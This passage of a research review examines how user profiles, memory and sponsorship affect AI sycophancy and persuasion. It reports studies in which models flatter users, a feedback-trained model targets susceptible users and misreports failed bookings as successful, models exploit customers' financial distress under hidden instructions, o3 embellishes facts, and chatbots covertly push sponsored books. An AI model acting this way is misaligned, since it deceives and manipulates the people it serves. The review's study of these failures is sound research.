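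The technical conversation, made up of questions and answers about mathematics, science and programming, slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so length alone can't explain the increase. The mismatched profile rules out the mere presence of a profile as the cause. It is less clear why personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement, because it did so even when it came from a different person. Chatty, personal text may make a model more agreeable, no matter whom it describes.

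The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the 14, so its increase was below 21.4 points, less than half of what Jain and colleagues measured. The two tests used different questions and graders, and the instruction to personalise may explain some of the gap.

Models also agreed inappropriately more often when people signalled in the message itself that they were less open to disagreement. Without any profile, the rate was 34.2% for messages that signalled little openness and 14.0% for those that signalled a lot.

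This stress test uses fictional people and leading messages, so it shows how sensitive the models are to a profile, but not how often real users get a worse answer because of one.

### Human feedback as the suspected cause

An older explanation blames human feedback. People like to hear that they are right, so they give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and a model trained on those ratings by RLHF learns to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three collections of human ratings:

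- In HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points.
- In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, the gap was 8.6 points.
- In Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries, it was 1.5 points.

In all three datasets, the two answers in a pair were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which led the researchers to doubt that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. But when users made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a wider gap than for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral claims was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable answer.

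A weak preference in the ratings could still produce a strong habit in a trained model. The theory of RLHF shows that a model that always gives the top-scoring answer can end up always doing what only a narrow majority preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preference but did not train a model on it, so they can't rule this out.

The researchers trained models to test another possible source of sycophancy, the grading rubrics that companies give to AI judges. Many developers now have a language model rate answers during training, using written criteria for qualities such as empathy. The researchers chose 20 such qualities that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded it. For example, the one for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position".

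For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the rates of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% and 36.9% respectively. The gap grew steadily during training and was in the same direction for all 20 values. When the researchers instead picked values at random, the direction varied. Carelessly written rubrics can therefore teach sycophancy, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often they do so at AI companies.

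A model's agreement with a user can come from both its training and the user's profile. Training may make the model tend to agree, while the profile supplies the views it agrees with. Only the agreement that a profile adds can count as a no-show failure.

### Memory systems and the role a model plays

Deployed assistants often store hundreds of facts and retrieve those that seem relevant to a question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested four such memory systems with 1,700 questions built from long dialogues. Some questions contained a factual error related to the user's interests, some invited the model to take the user's side in a moral or social dispute, and others referred to an event that had never come up. The table shows how well three of the models resisted sycophancy with and without memory, where 100 means full resistance. Each range covers the four memory systems.

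| Model | Factual errors: no memory | With memory | Value disputes: no memory | With memory | False memories: no memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 38–44 | 83 | 43–51 | 68 | 22–27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 56–62 | 88 | 56–67 | 26 | 14–17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 52–60 | 94 | 50–60 | 37 | 17–27 |

Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval, which returned stored facts even when a question had nothing to do with the user. The models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention, on average, as each token of the question. Attention measures how heavily a model weighs each piece of text, although it is an imperfect guide to what causes an answer. Filtering or compressing the retrieved facts helped only a little and often made the personalisation less useful.

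A system that recalls past conversations more accurately isn't necessarily safer. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system MemOS answered 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49% for a simple retrieval system. But MemOS did worse than the retrieval system on the benchmark as a whole, which covers irrelevant and repetitive personal references as well as sycophancy. On sycophancy alone, the two systems scored about the same with that model.

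Personal details do not always weaken a model's judgement. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models questions with and without a randomly chosen fictional persona, and had another model compare the answers. The personalised answers were usually warmer and more hedged. But on 250 requests for personal advice, models accepted the user's framing more readily with the persona in only 26.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the persona made no difference. Models used the persona to offer a different diagnosis. For instance, a model might tell someone who asks why colleagues exclude them that their own reserve plays a part.

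The test did not check whether the new diagnosis was right, so offering it may not show the independence a user would want from an adviser. Because the researchers assigned personas at random, a model could have been attributing a real person's problem to traits that person didn't have.

Kelley and Riedl also used disputes from the Reddit forum. The persona made answers more sympathetic but didn't change how models assigned blame. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, saw large changes in whether models faulted the user. One likely reason for the difference is that Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the persona.

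In debates, personal details made models more open to the user's view, the opposite of their effect in advice. A model argued for a position, and a simulated user then disagreed. The model's reply was more open with a persona attached in 72.6% of comparisons. For one model, Qwen3 235B, the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the persona with neutral text, and demographic details alone restored it.

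Giving that model a persona alone didn't make it significantly more likely to give in over ten rounds of argument, but it gave in more often when the user included personal experience in each rebuttal. The same happened when the model was defending a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against an immediate preference, such as training harder. The debate result is weaker evidence of harm because the researchers assigned the model its position, and a model may be right to give up a doubtful position. Abandoning a goal the user had set is closer to a real loss, at least when judged by the user's long-term interests.

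### Training that singles out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how a model could learn to treat some users much worse than others in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a small group gave them when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

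The model learned to use each user's background information to distinguish susceptible users from the rest. It encouraged the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. In most runs, the background described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when other details distinguished them. A susceptible user whose background contained no such details would presumably have received the same advice as the majority, so the harm depended on disclosing them.

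Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change when so few users were affected. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in another, where a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the harmful conversations were removed, it learned to talk users out of booking.

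The experiments used small models from 2024 and simulated ratings, and the researchers did not show that any company's product behaved this way. A later section covers the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in 2025.

More recent work shows that a model can exploit a disclosure without such training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when given the instruction, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

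Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. To isolate the effect of vulnerability, the researchers paired each message with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across nine open models, the instruction raised the rate at which replies exploited the customer's statement by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who said the opposite. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know it well.

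These figures describe how the models argued but don't establish that disclosure led to a worse recommendation. An assistant told to promote the voucher may promote it to everyone and change only its argument to suit the customer. Both customers in each pair disclosed something, so the comparison doesn't include anyone who disclosed nothing.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from the model's effect on people's beliefs and behaviour. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

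### What flattering advice does to people

An overly agreeable answer does little damage if the user ignores it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people, on how such answers affect users. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds (detailed in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint). The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not.

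People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Asking users whether they were satisfied would therefore not have revealed the problem. The experiment measured people's intentions and did not track whether they later apologised.

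For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral chatbot, although they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, participants tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

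Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest, forecast and share money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

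A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than people without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn useful facts from the advice and discount the flattery they have come to expect. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This fits the preference Ibrahim and colleagues found if people like validation only up to a point.

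The experiments also use different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot can give worse advice than a critical one and still be better than no chatbot. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about a quarrel in which they want to be right.

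None of these experiments varied how much the chatbot knew about the person, and the chatbots in the three-week study kept no memory between conversations. The experiments therefore measure the effects of sycophancy but not of profiles. A profile's effect can be roughly estimated from the experiment on real conflicts, in which the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's willingness to make amends by 0.49 points. If this effect grows in proportion to the chance of a sycophantic answer, a profile that raises that chance by 7 percentage points, the average that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, would lower willingness by about 0.03 points. The 45-percentage-point increase that Jain and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower it by about 0.22 points. In either case, the loss would fall entirely on the people whose answers changed.

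## Persuasion experiments in which the AI knows the person's values

Several experiments on persuasion, unlike those on flattery, vary how much the AI knows about each person. This can help show how much of the AI's persuasiveness comes from knowing the person and how much comes from its general skill at arguing.

### A game with a known best choice

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals on a topic such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on three things, and the target may like, dislike or not care about each of them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

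The payoffs allow a persuader to mislead the target with true statements. The target initially prefers proposal C. Learning two of the four missing facts would make it prefer A, which the persuader wants, but learning all four would make it prefer B. The table shows an example constructed from these rules. The target wants development speed, safety and public trust to increase. Each rise counts as one point and each fall as minus one.

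| Proposal | Effects the target knows | Effects it is missing | Total at the start | After two selected facts | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none on safety or trust | faster development | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | none on safety | faster development, more trust | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | more trust, none on development | less safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader mentions that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, but leaves out the good news about B. The target then chooses A and gets one point instead of a possible two.

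Even so, the target does better than if it had stayed with C, and the rules guarantee that it never does worse. After the two selected facts, A leads both B and C by at least one point. The other two facts must put B at least one point ahead of A, a swing of two. Each fact is worth at most one point, so each must raise B or lower A, and neither can change C. If at most one of them lowers A, A still at least ties with C. If both lower A, B's total stays the same, so B can finish ahead of C only if C was already two or more points behind A, which means A again at least ties with C.

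A persuader has to know what the target values and what information it lacks to pick the right two facts. Moore and colleagues showed this to some persuaders and hid it from others, who could learn it only by asking. In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal based on the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, persuaded the program in 65% of games when o3 was shown the program's values and missing information, and in 6% when it was not.

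The 6% is no better than chance. Of the nine facts, two must come out, two must stay hidden and five make no difference. A persuader who states $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

$$P = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

This peaks at about 7.5% when $n$ is six. When o3 couldn't see the target's values, it stated an average of 5.3 facts per game, many of which presumably worked against it. Human persuaders in the same position asked more questions, stated an average of 2.5 facts and succeeded in 29% of games.

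The games with hidden values only approximate a target that stays silent, because the program would answer any question. Compared with this baseline, revealing its values could leave the target better or worse off. In the example, a target that moves from C to A gains a point, while one that would otherwise have chosen B loses a point. Disclosure therefore harms the target on average only if more than half of the games it changes would otherwise have ended at B. This is possible because o3 tended to say too much when it didn't know the target's values, and a target that hears everything chooses B.

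### When people play the target

In the second experiment, people played the target. They received assigned values and earned a dollar whenever they chose the proposal that best fit those values. o3 persuaded 66% of them when it could see their values and 51% when it could not. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but 78 games are too few to rule out a gap of 30 percentage points.

Hiding the values probably mattered less here because people revealed them as they talked. A target might ask which option would do most for the environment. o3 asked about the target's values or knowledge only 0.4 times per game when they were hidden. People could also switch when the persuader's proposal looked as good as their own choice, whereas the program always kept its earlier choice in a tie.

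The third experiment used people's own views. Targets first answered a survey about what they would like to see increase or decrease, and some persuaders saw the answers. o3 succeeded in 17 of 18 games (94%) when it saw the answers and in 10 of 23 (43%) when it did not. These figures exclude the three-quarters of o3's games in which the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. The difference is not significant when those games are included, so the result is only suggestive.

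If the difference is real, letting the persuader see the survey answers led about 51 more people in every 100 to choose its proposal. Where the game matched their answers, each of these people got at least one point less than the best proposal would have given them, but no less than their first choice would have. Disclosing their answers therefore left them worse off if they would otherwise have found the best proposal, but not if they would have stayed with their first choice.

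This calculation assumes that people's values stayed the same and that o3 told them the truth, and neither is certain. Given the same facts, the rational program would have agreed with o3 in only 12% of these games, but people agreed in 66%. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 changed how much people cared about each effect, which would be a preference shift. o3 also embellished the facts. In one game, a target said that ocean health mattered most, and o3 replied that its preferred energy project would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%, a figure the game had not given it.

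### Personal data in debates and political conversations

Most other studies measure how far opinions move on questions with no known best answer. They can show that disclosure makes people easier to persuade, but not that the persuaded people are worse off.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received personal data about the participant, which Gizmodo lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this data was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Its odds of increasing agreement were 81.2% higher than those of human debaters (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%).

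That figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. The experiment also tested GPT-4 without the data, which is the silent baseline. A preprint of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that this version also did better than human debaters, but by a smaller margin that could be due to chance. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, takes this to suggest that personalisation was crucial. But finding a statistically significant advantage over humans for only one version doesn't establish that the two versions differ.

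Larger studies that compared AI with and without personal data found little or no gain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. They tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons the person had written for it.
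- They trained the model on earlier conversations labelled with such opinions, along with demographic and political details.
- They trained a second model to use all this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Together, these methods moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any of the studies added more than one point.

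Other changes mattered much more than personalisation. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their training after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so personalisation had about the same effect as one or two more claims. If personalisation adds 0.43 points to the basic 8.3, about 95% of the shift would have happened even if the person had disclosed nothing.

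Two smaller studies also found no clear advantage from tailoring messages to the person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each person and found that its tailored messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than untailored ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

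In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts caution against concluding that tailoring can't work, because they tested only one model with one way of prompting it, and later models might make better use of the data.

### Appeals written for the wrong person

A user profile can also be wrong, which might make the user harder to persuade. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others were written for a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts each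 person saw, and people wrote the rest.

The writers of the generic posts received no information about the reader, so these posts serve as a baseline for disclosing nothing. In the first experiment, with 658 people, wrongly personalised posts did worse than the generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, accurately personalised posts did better than the generic ones. Neither experiment found both effects. Participants had at most ten cents to give away, so the results may not apply to larger donations.

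These results suggest that someone who wants to resist an appeal might do best if the AI has a false profile of them, rather than a true one or none. Strategyproofness concerns gains from misreporting of this kind, while the participation constraint concerns gains from abstaining. But it is unclear whether accurate targeting leaves a reader worse off, because someone persuaded to give a few cents to cancer research may be glad of it later.

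Knowing someone's personality may help a persuader more than knowing their demographic details. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements matched to readers' personalities were more persuasive than unmatched ones, although later researchers have called the effect modest. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings about such advertisements didn't remove their advantage.

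### Persuasion adapted to bodily signals

People may also disclose information without meaning to, for example through a headset or a watch. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen. The person wore the headset in all four conversations, but the model received the measurements in only two of them. The other two served as a baseline.

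People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations (53%) when the model received the measurements and in 12 of 46 (26%) when it did not. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

The measurements may not have caused all of this difference, because the model was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the data and the instructions, in 15% when it had only the instructions and in 3% when it had only the data. The test did not measure whether the model inferred anyone's emotions correctly. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might be persuasive regardless of the person's heart activity. Testing the same instructions with random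 measurements would help to separate these explanations.

After two conversations, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Before this, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with sensing on than off. Afterwards, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant, but the effect on people's opinions did not clearly shrink. The explanation always came halfway through, so its effect can't be separated from that of fatigue or practice. One participant said that even after hearing about the sensing, they couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

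### How persuasive AI is without a profile

AI doesn't need personal data to persuade people better than experts do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, they moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

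The study had no condition in which the AI received personal profiles, so it can't compare people who disclosed their values with people who didn't. Its findings still help explain why a profile might add little. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it says. The models made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds, the models made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

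The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. So a user who reveals nothing about themselves can still end up with false beliefs.

Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. After talking to one or the other, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a fundraiser increased it by 6.6 pence.

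Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. How much a persuaded person loses may therefore depend on whether they act soon after the conversation, for example by voting or buying something.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

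People rarely ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics, so *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

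After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, an effect that could be due to chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Covert persuasion had little effect, partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But participants whose earlier conversations offered more opportunities to bring up basic income saw more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest opportunities, and they were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54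 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the conversation where the chatbot argued openly.

Some users seem to have noticed the covert arguments, since the covert group rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its covert arguments more frequent or forceful might lose customers.

Participants who already used AI were asked to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant, which makes the experiment unusually close to the use of a stored user profile. But people in every group could bring one, and there was no covert chatbot without profiles for comparison, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of disclosing preferences. If the profiles made covert persuasion stronger, the 0.034 effect already includes that increase, so it was probably small for this issue.

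Participants' stated positions also determined which side the chatbot argued. But a company that wanted everyone to support basic income could use the same arguments on users who had disclosed nothing.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with a silent baseline gave models different kinds of information, and the models could learn different amounts without it.

| Experiment | What the model received | What it could learn otherwise | Effect of receiving it |
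|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, program as target | exact values and missing facts | answers to its questions | 65% persuaded, up from 6% |
| Moore and colleagues, people with assigned values | exact values and missing facts | anything people volunteered | 66% persuaded, up from 51% (may be chance) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | opinions, reasons and demographic details | anything people said over about seven turns | 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale |
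| Caffier and colleagues | age, gender, politics and religiosity | nothing | more donated in one of two experiments |
| Wei and colleagues | heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt | anything people said | 53% moved towards the chatbot, up from 26% |

A conversation gives the model much of what a profile would contain. People who argue about a policy usually explain what they care about, so a model that starts without a profile soon has some of this information. Models can also infer a lot from conversations about other subjects, as in the tests where models described students' politics from study chats. A profile adds the most when the target volunteers nothing, as with the program in the first game, or when the information never comes up in conversation, as with a person's heart rate.

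The type of task probably matters too. In the game, the wrong fact could lead the target to choose B, so o3 had to know what to leave out. In a political conversation, an extra claim usually helps a little and seldom does much harm, so a model can make a lot of claims. A 280-character post has room for only one or two arguments, so choosing the right ones matters more. If this explanation is correct, disclosure should help a persuader most when it has little space or when some of the facts count against it. Both conditions are common in sales, which the next section covers.

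Existing reviews can't settle the matter. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found that the choice of model, the form of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies. But they had only 12 estimates, and only one, from the debates by Salvi and colleagues, involved personalisation.

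Most of these experiments also gave the AI much less information than an assistant might store after a year of daily use. A few demographic details are a poor guide to what would persuade a particular person. A more direct test would give two randomly chosen groups the same covertly persuasive assistant, but supply it with stored profiles for only one group.

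## Shopping experiments with AI assistants that favour sponsors

Shoppers have often just told an AI assistant what they like when it recommends products to them. The assistant usually describes each product in only a few sentences, and the product that earns the assistant's owner the most may not be the best match. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well an assistant can sell in this situation.

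In one experiment, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10. Some readers used an ordinary search page. Others told a chatbot what they wanted, and the chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek v3.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five titles closest to its query, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. Two of the ten titles on each search page were also sponsored, so a reader who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

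There were five conditions:

- **Search placement:** the search page listed the sponsored books first.
- **Chat placement:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first, but every book had its ordinary catalogue description.
- **Active persuasion:** the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as strongly, but readers received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
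- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot also had instructions to avoid raising suspicion, for example by giving all the books descriptions of similar length.

After choosing, readers could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Score for identifying promoted books | Kept the book | Kept it after learning the truth |
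|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The share of readers who chose a sponsored book differed by only 4.4 percentage points between the search page and the chatbot, a gap that could be chance. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade.

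Chat placement and active persuasion differ in two ways, because the chatbot wrote its own descriptions only when it was also favouring a sponsor. A better baseline for measuring the effect of sponsorship would have been a chatbot that described all five books honestly, with the reader's tastes in mind.

The results also don't show how readily models agree to favour a sponsor. Under active persuasion, Claude Opus 4.5 sold sponsored books to 67.9% of its readers, the highest rate of the five models, although the differences between models could be due to chance. In the simulated flight tests, it recommended the sponsored option only 28% of the time. The two rates may differ because the instructions for active persuasion told the models that participants had consented to being deceived.

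### How the chatbots used readers' tastes

Participants had answered a survey about their reading habits, but the chatbots' instructions did not include the answers. The chatbots got information about a participant's tastes only from the conversation.

The chatbots did use this information. Salvi and his co-authors had three language models check every book description for eleven persuasive strategies, and counted a strategy only if all three found it. Under active persuasion, the chatbots linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than they did other books. For example, a chatbot might tell someone who loved *The Goldfinch* that they would feel at home with the sponsored book. The chatbots also praised sponsored books in superlatives 96 points more often, and made claims about their reception that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue 43 points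 more often. Provably false claims were rare.

The assistants also made books without a sponsor sound worse. They attached caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often.

These two strategies predicted readers' choices better than personal appeals did. Warning readers only about the other books, instead of treating all the books equally, was associated with a 20.9-point rise in the chance that the reader chose the sponsored one. The rise was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 points for personal appeals.

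If the association between personal appeals and choosing a sponsored book were causal, removing a 65-point difference in personal appeals would lower the share choosing one by roughly 8 points (0.65 × 11.8), from 61% to 53%. That is still nearly twice the rate under chat placement.

The estimate could be too high, because the chatbots chose their strategies in response to each conversation, and readers who were easier to persuade may also have received more personal appeals. It could also be too low if the warnings relied on readers' tastes too, as they may have. One example in the coding guide calls a book clever but warns that it takes a dystopian angle rather than one of personal encounters. A warning like this works best if the conversation has shown which angle the reader wanted.

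The difference in personal appeals fell from 65 points to 33 when the models concealed their persuasion, apparently because an obvious personal appeal might reveal it.

### Disclosure to a sponsored assistant

Readers in all five conditions could say as much as they liked about their tastes, so the experiment measures the effect of the assistant's conflict of interest but not the effect of revealing preferences. Measuring the effect of revealing preferences would also require readers who revealed less, such as only a genre.

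Those readers might well have ended up with worse books. The sponsored title was always one of the five closest matches, so a detailed request would usually improve even the book that the chatbot was pushing. Suppose the values of the books to a reader were as follows:

| | Reader names only a genre | Reader describes their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| Sponsored chatbot | $3.50 | $6.00 |

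Sponsorship costs the more open reader $1 and the other reader 50 cents, because the chatbot knows more about the open reader's preferences. But the open reader still gets a book worth $2.50 more to them than if they had said little, so this is not a no-show failure. It would be one only if the sponsored chatbot used the extra information to find a book worth less than $3.50 to the reader. This is more likely if the sponsor chooses which products to promote, or if the assistant can change the price.

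### Whether readers lost by being persuaded

Readers who faced active persuasion kept their book about as often as those who used the search page. They were also about as confident that it suited them and about as likely to say they would read it within a month. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced these readers, since people who had merely given in would have taken the dollar instead.

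However, the choice between a book and $1 shows only whether the book was worth more than $1 to the reader. Someone steered from a book worth $1.80 to one worth $1.20 would keep the book in either case, so the test would miss the loss. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2. The average would also understate any loss among readers who were steered, because persuasion changed the choice of only about 34 readers in every 100, compared with chat placement.

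Readers also made the first choice while they still believed what the chatbot had told them, so the second choice comes closer to testing whether they later endorsed what they had picked. Under active persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to cash once they knew the truth, compared with 10 of about 133 on the search page. A few people switched from cash to their book. Some of those who gave up their book were probably objecting to the manipulation rather than the book, because the share keeping it also fell by 3.2 points under chat placement, where the chatbot had added no praise. Even after learning the truth, readers who had faced active persuasion kept their books slightly more often than readers in either placement condition.

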